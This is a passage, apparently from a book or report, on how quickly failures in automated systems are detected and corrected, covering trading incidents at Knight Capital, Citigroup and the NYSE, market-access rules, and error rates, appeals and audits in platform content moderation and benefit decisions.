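At the opening, Knight's senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account where Knight temporarily held trades that its systems could not match to a customer order. Because the account also held positions from other sources, they could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they passed the account's $2 million limit in less than a second, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order.

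The main monitoring tool, PMON, raised no alarms and relied entirely on people to watch it. It did not display the limits, so viewers had to know them already. It fell behind and gave inaccurate reports when trading was heavy, so a runaway system made the monitor less reliable. PMON also could not stop orders.

Knight then left the response mainly to its technology team, who looked for the cause while SMARS continued to trade. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code, which was the most recent change, from the seven servers where it was working. The old Power Peg code was still on those servers, and incoming orders now activated it there too.

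Staff therefore spotted the symptom early, but spent much of the remaining delay trying to understand it. Disconnecting SMARS would have ended the faulty trading whatever the cause, and at the average rate of loss, doing so after five minutes would have limited the total to about $50 million. It would also have interrupted genuine business, as SMARS carried at least 1 per cent of all trading in listed US shares. Someone would have had to accept that certain disruption without knowing how bad the fault was. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance for its technology staff on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Such guidance lets people weigh the disruption of a shutdown before a fault occurs, when taking an hour to discuss it does not add to the losses.

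Knight could also have caught the fault by comparing the orders entering SMARS with those leaving it. This check would have shown that the program was ordering many times the number of shares customers had asked for, even if nobody knew about Power Peg or the missed server. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group. It also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether others could send erroneous orders.

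### What a US broker must check before an order leaves

The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of failure in November 2010. The Market Access Rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. It requires controls reasonably designed to reject an order in three situations:

- The order would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital threshold set beforehand.
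- Its price or size falls outside appropriate limits, either alone or together with other orders over a short period.
- It appears to duplicate another order.

The broker must also block orders that break other trading rules and restrict its systems to people it has authorised. Surveillance staff must receive reports of trades immediately. With narrow exceptions, the broker must manage all these controls itself, so a fast-trading customer cannot set its own limits. The broker must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

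According to the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), the rule allows manual checks when a floor broker takes an order by telephone, writes it on a paper ticket and trades it by hand. If any electronic system helps to carry out the trade, the checks must be automatic. This follows the principle Bainbridge proposed for industrial plants, that safeguards should act as fast as failures develop.

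The rule does not set the level of the thresholds. SEC staff expect brokers to use reasonable business judgement, and to be able to show how the chosen figure meaningfully limits their exposure. In the loss formula, this figure is the tolerance. Brokers choose it with their own capital in mind, but a faulty system can also harm other investors. In 37 of the stocks Knight traded that morning, its trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10 per cent. As a result, some other investors got worse prices and some got better ones.

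Knight had been subject to the rule for about a year when SMARS failed, and its staff had concluded that the firm complied. They had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that each one worked. They had not considered what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned, so they did not know which controls were missing. The SEC (2013) imposed a $12 million penalty in its first enforcement action under the rule. The fault had already cost Knight 38 times as much, so the penalty probably added little to its reasons for wanting better controls.

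### Alerts within five seconds, and a way to cancel orders

European law goes further than the US rule on what happens after a firm starts sending orders. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets technical standards for firms that trade by algorithm, and the UK kept a version of it after leaving the EU. Article 15 requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders, and on the number of messages a firm may send. It also requires a throttle on each strategy that automatically switches the system off after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

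Article 16 requires both the trader in charge and a risk-control function to monitor a firm's algorithms in real time while the firm is sending orders. The risk-control function must not report to that trader and must be able to challenge them. Their systems must generate an alert within five seconds of the relevant event. The firm must also test its contact procedures, including those for outside trading hours, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency. A rule like this would have helped the retailer's bookkeeper, who spent twenty minutes looking for her manager.

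The five-second limit applies only to the alert, which software controls. The firm must then take remedial action "as soon as possible". The regulation sets no deadline for this human response, which is understandable because nobody can say in advance how long a diagnosis will take. At Knight's average rate, SMARS would have made about 7,400 trades in five seconds, and the firm would have lost under $1 million. If it had then taken 20 minutes to respond, it would have lost about $200 million. A firm can therefore meet the five-second limit and still react far too slowly.

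Article 12 requires a firm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues. When a firm asked whether this meant linking all its systems to a single button, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, restated the requirement in *Kill functionality* (2017). The firm must also be able to trace each order to the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible. Knight's staff could not do this with the positions in their holding account.

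Cancelling unexecuted orders does not undo trades that have already happened, and reversing those is a separate and much slower process. It also does not stop a faulty program from sending new orders a moment later. At Knight, somebody would have had to shut down SMARS as well. Article 14 of the regulation addresses this by requiring a firm to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorder in the market.

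### Price moves that end before anyone can react

Some market events are over well before a five-second alert arrives. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), Johnson and colleagues searched US share-trading data from the firm Nanex, starting in 2006, for what they called ultrafast extreme events. An event counted if a stock's price moved in one direction by at least 0.8 per cent, over at least ten trades, within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 such events, according to *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018). Johnson and colleagues' benchmark for human speed was the 650 milliseconds a chess grandmaster needs to realise that a king is in check, according to Quartz's *What if someone told you the stock market crashed*.

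Johnson and colleagues concluded that at these speeds the market enters an "all-machine phase", in which algorithms react to one another through many small orders and people play no part. Other researchers accept that the events happen but dispute this explanation. Braun and colleagues examined 5,529 events in large US stocks during 2007 and 2008. In about 60 per cent of them, a single market order (an order to trade at once at the best available price) moved the price by at least 0.5 per cent. In more than 40 per cent, a single order met the full 0.8 per cent criterion. A person can place a single large order, so these events do not require algorithms reacting to each other. The evidence is weakened by data that recorded times only to the nearest second, which forced the researchers to widen the window to two seconds.

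In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, Golub and colleagues (2012) blamed these crashes on market rules and the division of trading among many exchanges. They particularly blamed the aggressive use of intermarket sweep orders, which let a trader buy or sell through several price levels at one exchange without waiting for it to check prices elsewhere. According to Braun and colleagues, Golub and colleagues found that such orders started about 68 per cent of the crashes.

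More precise data also point away from a chain reaction among algorithms. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, studied 100 heavily traded US stocks in each of two years, with times recorded to the millisecond or better. They counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, but 492 of the 2021 events fell on 28 January, when traders who had bet against certain stocks were rushing to buy them back. Of those 492, 444 were in American Airlines shares. In both years most events came just after the main session opened or after it closed, when there were few offers to buy or sell. Henrichs and colleagues think many events begin when traders cancel offers and leave a gap, so that the next market order moves the price a long way, whether a person or a program placed it. They could not test this explanation directly because they did not have complete records of the offers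 in the market.

The liquidity explanation seems to have better support, but either way, an event that lasts 1.5 seconds ends before anyone monitoring it can step in. The cause matters more for prevention. If single large orders start most events, a broker can prevent many of them by limiting the size of its own orders. If the events come from algorithms at different firms reacting to one another, the price could jump even when every firm stays within its limits, so only the exchange could prevent them.

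A count of sudden price moves does not measure harm. In the 2007–08 data, about a quarter of the moves had almost completely reversed after a single trade. But around 30 per cent had reversed by less than a fifth even after dozens of trades, so anyone who sold at the bottom of those did badly.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Most costly failures last long enough for people to act. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority describes a trading error at Citigroup's London broker that lasted nearly 14 minutes. The broker's systems produced alerts within seconds.

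On a UK bank holiday, a trader wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares but typed 58 million into the units field instead of the value field, creating a basket worth $444 billion. Another field, which showed the basket's value, should have revealed the mistake. But a data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 for each unit and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and continued.

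| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 08:48 | The desk that monitors internal trades hands over to another desk because of staff leave |
| 08:54 | The trader enters the basket |
| 08:56 | A pop-up lists 711 warnings, and the trader overrides all the optional ones |
| 08:56:40 | An algorithm starts selling |
| 08:56:46 | The last of 284 alerts about very large orders reaches the monitoring screen |
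| 09:07 | The trader sees an unexpected position and finds the mistake |
| 09:10:30 | After several attempts, the trader cancels the order |
| 09:31 | A second monitoring team e-mails the covering desk |
| About 13:30 | The second team, having had no reply, follows up |

The detection delay was a little over ten minutes, and the intervention delay was three and a half minutes. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million. A broad index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the first sales.

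The 284 alerts appeared within six seconds, but the desk responsible for acting on them was a stand-in that usually monitored clients' orders. Its staff saw the market fall, telephoned other desks, checked the news and answered worried clients, but did not connect the fall to their own firm. They learned of Citigroup's part in it from a senior manager after the trader had cancelled the order. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises large banks and investment firms, noted in its *Final Notice* (2024) that the monitoring system showed that all 284 orders came from one desk and one trader. Citigroup's staff therefore had the information they needed to trace the fall to their own firm, whereas Knight's staff could not identify the source of the position they had seen.

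The second monitoring team's system filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, so the team saw only a small fraction of the money involved. Filtering is a reasonable response to too many alerts, but this filter evidently did not account for the amount at stake. Citigroup had come across a related weakness in a 2018 incident that cost $2.7 million, when staff handled alerts in sequence because their screen did not rank them by size.

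Citigroup's preventive controls stopped much more than its monitors did. Hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, removed $248 billion of the basket at the start. Further controls stopped another $7 billion from reaching the selling algorithm and later suspended orders worth $163 billion. The soft blocks, which a trader can override, stopped nothing. The first pop-up showed only the first 18 of its 711 lines, and the trader could dismiss it without scrolling down. The trader also clicked "OK" on a second pop-up, which showed a total of about $196 billion.

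The selling algorithm's slow pace also helped, because most of the order could still be cancelled. The trader had chosen a method that spreads sales over the rest of the day, so in nearly 14 minutes the algorithm had sold less than 1 per cent of the $189 billion it had received.

A hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, most recently set at $4 billion, but the firm had not introduced one in London. Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved by more than a set limit after the order arrived. Citigroup had raised that limit from 5 to 15 per cent during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since. At 15 per cent, the control suspended eight orders. The two regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority considered the failings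 worse because it had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls since 2018. It also found that traders in another part of the business had changed a limit on order size 985 times in about a year without the required approval.

Like Citigroup, TD Securities (USA) left soft blocks unsupervised. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* reports an $85,000 fine under the Market Access Rule. Until July 2025, the firm had no adequate system for recording and reviewing its traders' overrides. Such a record would not stop an individual bad order, but it would show managers which warnings traders routinely dismiss. Managers could then remove the useless warnings or turn the important ones into hard blocks.

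### When something fails to happen

In March 2026 the SEC fined the New York Stock Exchange $9 million over a fault that was harder to see than Knight's or Citigroup's, because the exchange's systems had failed to act. On 23 January 2023 staff switched on a backup trading system for planned maintenance and mistakenly left it running overnight, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits NYSE with $9M penalty over 2023 opening auction failure*. Because both systems were running the next morning, the primary system treated the opening auctions, which set the day's first prices, as already complete for 2,824 of the exchange's 3,421 listed securities. BNN Bloomberg's *NYSE fined US$9 million by SEC over glitch that disrupted stock market* (2026) reports wild swings in the share prices of some of the largest companies.

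Staff at the New York Stock Exchange at first believed everything was working normally. About 40 minutes after the opening, they realised that auctions had not run, according to GRC Report's *SEC Fines NYSE $9 Million After Systems Failure Disrupts Thousands of Trades*. They took nearly 90 minutes to learn the full extent of the failure, according to Markets Media's *SEC Fines NYSE $9m for Opening Auction Glitch* (2026). By then automatic rules had paused trading in 84 securities, and the exchange later had to deal with thousands of cancelled trades. It settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

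The SEC found that the exchange had no written procedures for checking whether its opening auctions had taken place. A system can process trades without error messages and still have skipped a step. To notice this, someone has to decide beforehand what should happen by a certain time and compare it with what did. The exchange could easily have done so by counting the auctions a minute after the 9.30 opening, since it knew how many securities were due to open.

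## Review and appeal: automated content moderation

A social network loses almost nothing when it wrongly removes a post, so its staff have less reason to look for the fault than staff at a trading firm, which loses its own money when its program fails. Often only the person who wrote the post knows about the mistake, so social networks learn of many mistakes through complaints. An appeal can correct a single mistake, but it is a slow and unreliable way to find a fault that affects thousands of posts.

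Platforms detect forbidden posts automatically in two main ways. One uses a classifier, a program trained on examples, to estimate how likely each post is to break a rule. The platform acts if the estimate passes a threshold. The other uses a matching bank to apply reviewers' earlier judgements to copies. Once reviewers have judged that an image breaks a rule, the platform converts it into a string of data called a hash and acts on any other image that matches.

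A user whose post is removed can complain to the platform. A reviewer or a second automated system then upholds the removal or restores the post. In the European Union, a user who is still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body, although its decisions do not bind the platform. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, created these rights and also requires platforms to send a record of each moderation decision to a public database.

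### How many decisions, and how long they take

In September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed 3.8 billion decisions from the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Platforms had labelled 43 per cent of them fully automated. Many of these decisions do not concern posts. Maynard's separate breakdown of the same records, also titled *DSA Transparency Database*, shows that a few marketplaces dominate the totals. Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month.

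Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, counted 630 million moderation decisions by the eight largest social networks in the second half of 2025, about 3.4 million a day. It is uncertain how many were automated. TikTok labelled 91 per cent of its decisions fully automated. Facebook and Instagram labelled none that way, although their transparency reports describe extensive automation. X recorded almost all its decisions as manual, yet dated them to the day the user posted the content, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible.

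The totals also conflict. For the same six months, TikTok sent the database 169 million decisions made on its own initiative and under its own rules, but listed 259 million in its transparency report. For users' videos on YouTube, there were 170,000 decisions in the database and 30 million in the transparency report. TikTok and X also submitted their records late, with median delays of about 18 and 31 days respectively. The EU created the database so that outsiders could examine individual decisions, which they can't do when the decisions are missing.

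Users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms in the Digital Services Act's first two years, and the platforms reversed 30 per cent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Far fewer people go on to an outside body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about six social networks. It received just over 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026 and took 65 days on average to decide a case, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

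The table converts these totals into daily figures. The first row covers eight social networks, while the second and third cover online platforms of every kind.

| Step | Volume in the EU | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A platform removes or restricts content | 3.4 million decisions a day | From the moment of upload to more than a year after posting |
| The user appeals to the platform | About 226,000 a day | YouTube allows 30 days to appeal |
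| The platform reverses its decision | About 68,000 a day | Not included in the Commission's figures |
| The user goes to Appeals Centre Europe | About 66 a day | 65 days on average, and up to three months |

The range in the first row is wide because platforms scan old content as well as new. On Pinterest, the median decision came 372 days after the user posted the content.

Reviewing only appealed decisions takes far fewer people than reviewing every decision. If each review took three minutes, as in the retailer's case, 226,000 appeals a day would occupy about 1,400 people working eight-hour days. Checking all 3.4 million social media decisions would occupy about 21,000. Relying on appeals leaves most decisions unexamined and assumes that people affected by a mistake will usually complain.

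### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Platforms reverse 30 per cent of the decisions that users appeal, but the error rate across all decisions may differ, because users with a good case are probably more likely to appeal. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly. One in ten of the wronged users appeals, as does one in fifty of the others, making 280 appeals. If the reviewers judge every appeal correctly, they restore 100 posts, a reversal rate of about 36 per cent, although only 10 per cent of the removals were wrong.

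The reversal rate can also change when removals are just as accurate as before. If a more confusing complaint form halves the number of wronged users who appeal, reviewers restore 50 posts out of 230 appeals. The reversal rate falls to 22 per cent, and a manager might conclude that the system had improved.

Appeal figures barely narrow the possible error rate of removals. In one quarter covered by Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube removed 9.1 million videos, users appealed against 369,398 of the removals, and reviewers reinstated 46,372 videos. About 4 per cent of removals led to an appeal, and 13 per cent of appeals succeeded. Even if the reviewers were always right, the error rate could in theory be anywhere from 0.5 per cent, if everyone with a good case appealed, to 96 per cent, if everyone who did not appeal had a good case. To narrow the range, somebody has to examine a random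 sample of all removals, including those that nobody disputed.

The rate at which an appeals body overturns platforms' decisions can depend as much on how it counts cases as on who appeals. Appeals Centre Europe made about 10,300 decisions in its reporting year. In 72 per cent of them, the Centre decided for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the disputed content. Platforms lost 88 per cent of cases with these defaults included, and 59 per cent of the cases in which the Centre saw the content. Neither figure is an error rate for social media, because the cases came from people persistent enough to pursue a dispute that could last three months.

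Appeals can still be a useful warning. If the same kinds of users appeal about as often as before but suddenly win twice as many cases, as happened at YouTube in 2020, the removals have probably become less accurate.

### YouTube in spring 2020

YouTube normally uses software to find suspicious videos and people to judge them. Each quarter its reviewers clear millions of videos that the software has flagged. In March 2020 the company sent many reviewers home because of the pandemic. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company then let the software remove many more videos without review, even though some harmless ones would be lost. The alternative was to remove only as many videos as the remaining reviewers could check, which would have left some harmful ones online.

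The table compares the last quarter before the change took full effect with the first full quarter after it. The removal totals come from Tubefilter (2020), the appeals from the BBC's *YouTube video removals doubled during lockdown* and the reinstatements from The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
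|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Videos reinstated | About 41,000 | About 161,000 |
| Share of removals appealed | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated per 1,000 removed | 7 | 14 |

TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* puts first-quarter removals at 5.6 million, which makes little difference to the ratios.

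Users appealed against almost the same share of removals in both quarters, but the share of appeals that succeeded doubled. The simplest explanation is that a larger share of the removals were wrong. Appeals may understate the increase, because YouTube had stopped issuing strikes, the penalties that can eventually lead users to lose their channels, for most videos it removed without human review. Users who received no strike had less reason to appeal.

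However, these figures combine the effects of less human review and a lower threshold for removal. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy to catch more harmful videos. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000, according to TheWrap. People may also have uploaded different videos during lockdown.

YouTube expected errors and prepared for them by suspending most strikes and assigning extra staff to appeals. This moved some of its scarce review capacity from checking videos before removal to correcting mistakes afterwards. By September it was bringing reviewers back. Even with the extra appeals staff, nobody rechecked the 97 per cent of removals that users did not appeal.

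### One cartoon in a matching bank

YouTube's errors came from millions of separate judgements, whereas at Facebook one wrong judgement about a cartoon caused many removals, which continued even after successful appeals.

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review moderation on Facebook and Instagram, reconstructed the case in *Colombian police cartoon* (2022). In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that imitated the national police crest and showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Meta's rules allowed the cartoon, but a reviewer mistakenly added it to a matching bank for material about criminal organisations. Meta told the Board that two reviewers must agree before an image enters such a bank, so this safeguard had either failed or been missing.

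In January 2022, 16 months after the user posted the cartoon, Facebook removed it because it matched an image in the bank. The user appealed, and Meta upheld the removal but cited a different rule. Meta later admitted that both decisions were wrong.

Facebook also removed other people's copies of the cartoon. Users appealed against 215 of these removals and won 210 of the appeals. Each successful appeal restored one post but left the cartoon in the bank, so Facebook would still remove the next copy.

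Meta had a monitor designed to catch this. Around the time the user's post was removed, the number of successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers. A month later nobody had reviewed the cartoon's entry in the bank, and Meta removed it only after the Board had chosen the case. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the team that could re-examine the image. As at Citigroup, people received an alert and did not act on it, although here the delay lasted weeks instead of minutes.

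Meta verified the total number of removals for the Board but barred the Board from publishing it, saying the figure did not accurately reflect the quality of the matching system. The 215 appeals therefore give only a minimum. If users appealed at the same rate as on YouTube, about 4 per cent of removals, Facebook would have removed more than 5,000 copies. But people may be more likely to appeal the removal of a political cartoon than of an ordinary video, so the real number could be far lower.

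Meta's response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, describes an "appeals circuit breaker" that some of the company's teams had adopted and more were expected to adopt. After a small number of successful appeals against a bank entry, if they make up a reasonable share of all appeals against it, the circuit breaker pauses the entry until someone has reviewed it. Meta said that for some established banks, staff already identified entries with many appeals within 48 hours. It declined to publish error rates for each bank, arguing that later stages of the process may correct earlier errors and that the figures would mislead without that context.

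A circuit breaker would probably have needed only days to stop the removal of new posts containing the cartoon, but it would have done less for old ones. Meta can set a bank to scan existing content, and it must have done so here, since the user's post was more than a year old. One such scan could remove every old copy before the first appeal arrives. After correcting a bank entry, the platform therefore also has to restore all the posts the entry removed, whether or not their authors complained. Meta eventually did this for the cartoon and cancelled the penalties on the users' accounts.

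### Suspended accounts

A wrongly suspended account usually harms its owner more than a wrongly removed post, because the owner loses photographs, contacts and customers all at once. In 2025 many Instagram and Facebook users said that Meta had falsely accused them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation and suspended their accounts. More than 500 people contacted the BBC about lost accounts, according to CTV News' *Meta accounts being disabled for unclear reasons*. They included a Dutch shop owner who had lost an account with more than 5,000 followers.

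Meta did not say how many of the suspensions were mistakes. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reports that Meta announced in July 2025 that it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and images relating to children. Many of those removals were presumably right, and the 500 complaints came from people who chose to contact a broadcaster, so neither number gives an error rate. A BBC story carried by RTC 89 FM reports that the chair of a South Korean parliamentary committee said Meta had acknowledged possible wrongful suspensions in the country. It also describes a man who took his case to journalists and regained his accounts almost a week after they were banned.

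Similar complaints continued in 2026. Knowles (2026), in *Facebook, Instagram pages disabled after being wrongly accused of 'child endangerment'*, describes four cases around Chicago, including that of a mother who lost access to a diabetes support group for her daughter. All the account holders found the appeals process frustrating.

Some users may never reach a human reviewer, although the DSA bars platforms from deciding complaints by automated means alone. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users who appeal against a wrongful ban by Meta often have no option except more AI. TechRadar's *Meta deleted 20 years of one woman's 'digital memories'* reports that an AI system closed one woman's case without letting her appeal. A second system can be a useful check if it has different information or makes different mistakes. If it only repeats the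 first system's judgement, the user has not had an independent review.

Outside review has not solved the problem. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts, its most common type of case, but could examine the content in fewer than 150. Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of its more than 4,600 cases. Platforms sometimes told the Centre that they could not find the material, and sometimes sent the user's profile text. The Centre sided with the user in 35 per cent of the cases it could examine, but this figure may not be typical because platforms determined which cases those were. Most of the other users received a default decision in their favour, which the platform could ignore.

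The lack of evidence also makes suspicions of bias hard to confirm or rule out. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Meta's suspensions often affect queer and progressive accounts, and that critics accuse the company of censorship. Because Meta suspends people without giving clear reasons, outsiders can hardly distinguish deliberate censorship from a badly tuned classifier. In June 2026 the Oversight Board expressed "due process concerns" about how Meta bans accounts, according to *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (Bell, 2026).

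### What happened when Meta automated less

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would cut back automated enforcement. It would use its software mainly for illegal content and severe violations, and rely more on users' reports for lesser ones. It turned off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the confidence its software needed before removing a post, and sometimes required several layers of review.

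Meta explained the change with an estimate of its own errors. In December 2024 it removed millions of items every day, and according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes, not counting action against large spam attacks. By the end of March 2025 it had halved its mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75 per cent. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* points out that Meta did not explain how it had calculated the first reduction.

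Social Media Today objects that a company will make fewer mistakes anyway if it removes much less content. Meta's later figures support this. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the company's worldwide precision, the share of removals that were correct, at more than 90 per cent on Facebook and more than 87 per cent on Instagram. If the share of wrong removals had fallen from 15 to 10 per cent and the number of removals had stayed the same, mistakes would have fallen by only a third. To reduce mistakes by 75 per cent, Meta would also have had to remove about 60 per cent less content. This is only a rough check, because the reductions are for the United States and the precision figures are global, but it suggests that most of the improvement came from removing less.

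Even a precision of 90 per cent leaves many errors. Nightingale writes in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* that Meta's third-quarter figures imply more than 36.5 million wrong removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, together more than half a million a day. Meta also expresses its errors as less than 0.1 per cent of everything that users posted. That figure can also be correct, but it is low mainly because Meta leaves more than 99 per cent of content alone, so someone deciding how far to trust the removal system needs the precision figure instead.

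By mid-2026 precision was about 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). An average can hide short failures, such as a bug in late 2025 that more than doubled the number of wrong removals for what Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) calls "a very brief period".

Precision also doesn't account for the harmful posts that a system misses. In the EU reports that Trujillo and colleagues studied, Facebook reported that its automated moderation had a precision of 96 per cent but a recall, the share of rule-breaking content caught, of 52 per cent. A system with those rates would catch 520 of every 1,000 forbidden posts, miss 480 and wrongly remove about 22 permitted posts. Raising the threshold for removal usually improves precision but lowers recall.

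Meta measures the effect of missed posts by prevalence, the estimated share of all views that go to forbidden content. In the first quarter after the change, the prevalence of bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent to 0.07–0.08 per cent, and the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent to about 0.09 per cent. Meta attributed the second increase partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes. By the second quarter of 2026, violent and graphic content had reached 0.20–0.21 per cent, roughly three times its level before the change. The policy may explain only a little of that rise, because Meta had also changed how reviewers label the samples it measures, and it attributes the latest increase to world events. Prevalence in most other categories stayed about the same. On this evidence, Meta avoided many wrong removals with a fairly small measured increase in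 views of forbidden content, although even 0.01 per cent of Facebook views is a large number.

After cutting back on automation, Meta plans to increase it again over the next few years by relying more on large language models and less on human review. It already uses these models to clear harmless posts from review queues, and says they perform better than people in some policy areas. If the models are as accurate as Meta's tests suggest, reviewers will have more time for difficult cases. But they will also see fewer ordinary ones, so Meta will depend more on samples and appeals to discover when a model is making mistakes.

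### When moderation comes too late

Slower removals would give reviewers more time, but harmful posts do much of their damage early. In March 2019 a gunman livestreamed his attack on worshippers in Christchurch, New Zealand, on Facebook. By Facebook's account, the first user report arrived 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Over the next day the company removed 1.5 million copies of the video, or about 17 a second, which is faster than any team of reviewers could have judged them. Matching software, the same kind of technology that wrongly removed the Colombian cartoon, blocked 1.2 million of these copies at upload, before anyone on Facebook could watch them.

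Since June 2022, an EU regulation has required platforms to remove terrorist content within one hour of receiving an order from a national authority. The rule therefore limits the intervention delay but not the time the authority takes to find the content. Truong and colleagues (2025), whom Trujillo and colleagues cite, conclude that removing illegal content late makes moderation ineffective.

YouTube's experience in 2020 also shows the benefit of acting early. Its chief product officer said that more than half of the 11 million videos removed that spring had no views, and more than 80 per cent had fewer than ten, according to Input's *YouTube’s AI moderators flag far more videos than humans do*. The harmful videos among them were therefore removed before almost anyone saw them, but videos wrongly removed before their first view never had the chance to find an audience.

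Automation can also leave harmful content online. Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes an explicit AI-generated image on Instagram that was apparently based on a real photograph of a woman. Another user reported it, but nobody reviewed the report within 48 hours, so Meta's system closed it automatically. The system then closed the appeal the same way. Meta removed the image only after the Oversight Board took up the case. Closing old reports automatically keeps the backlog under control, but in this case it had the same effect as a decision to leave the image up, even though nobody had reviewed the report.

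Among cases in which it saw the content, Appeals Centre Europe overturned 63 per cent of platforms' decisions to leave posts up and 52 per cent of their decisions to remove them. Three campaign groups brought more than 1,000 of the cases about posts left up, mostly concerning hate speech. The Centre ruled for the groups in 68 per cent of these cases, but knew of only a handful in which the platform had then acted on its decision.

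Delay does similar damage to people whose posts were harmless. In October 2026 Instagram's automated security system suspended the account of No Kings, a coalition opposed to President Trump, while its supporters were protesting across the United States. Business Standard's *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta* (2026) reports that Meta apologised and said a Claude AI tool had triggered the suspension. Meta's engineers found that "reading" activity by the accounts had set off the system, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026). Wallace's *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (2026) reports that Meta also blamed errors in its systems for restrictions that autumn on the Brazilian president Lula's campaign and a Florida candidate for the US Senate.

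Restoring an account brings back its photographs and followers, but not the people who would have read its posts during a protest or an election campaign. A correct decision after a 65-day dispute can therefore come too late to help the account holder much. Platforms can reduce this loss by deciding the most urgent appeals first and by having a person quickly check suspensions of accounts that many people are following at that moment. These checks would add little work, because such accounts are a tiny fraction of the total, and would not delay the removal of a video like the one from Christchurch.

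## Audit after the fact: automated benefit and insurance decisions

Appeals are even rarer in American health insurance than on social media. Insurers denied more than 49 million claims in 2021, and customers appealed against about 0.2 per cent of the denials, according to federal data reported by PBS. Auditors can examine the decisions that nobody contested, usually by checking a sample afterwards.

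### What auditors need and how long they take

Auditors need a complete log of decisions, because they cannot sample decisions that are missing from it. For each decision, they also need the data and the rule used to make it. Someone who does not answer to the system's managers must then judge the sampled decisions, and someone must have the power to order corrections.

Suppose a benefits office makes 100,000 automated decisions a year and auditors check 300 of them. The times below are illustrative.

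| Step | Time if all goes well | What can delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the log and the reasons | One day | Auditors have to ask employers for old pay records |
| Draw a random sample | Minutes | The office keeps its decisions in several systems |
| Judge 300 cases at half an hour each | One week for four people | Cases need specialist knowledge |
| Hear the office's reply | One month | The office disputes the findings in court |
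| Find and correct similar cases | Several months | The log does not record reasons |

Adding auditors shortens the third step but does little to shorten the others. The wait before the audit can be longer than the audit itself. If an office audits once a year, the audit will begin an average of six months after a fault starts, and by then the software will have made another 50,000 decisions.

### What 300 checks can find

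If a share p of decisions is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n decisions contains at least one error is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1 per cent of decisions are wrong, auditors who check 300 at random have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.99^300). The total number of decisions hardly affects this, so a sample of 300 works about as well for 10 million decisions as for 100,000. Auditors need a much larger sample to have the same chance of finding rarer errors.

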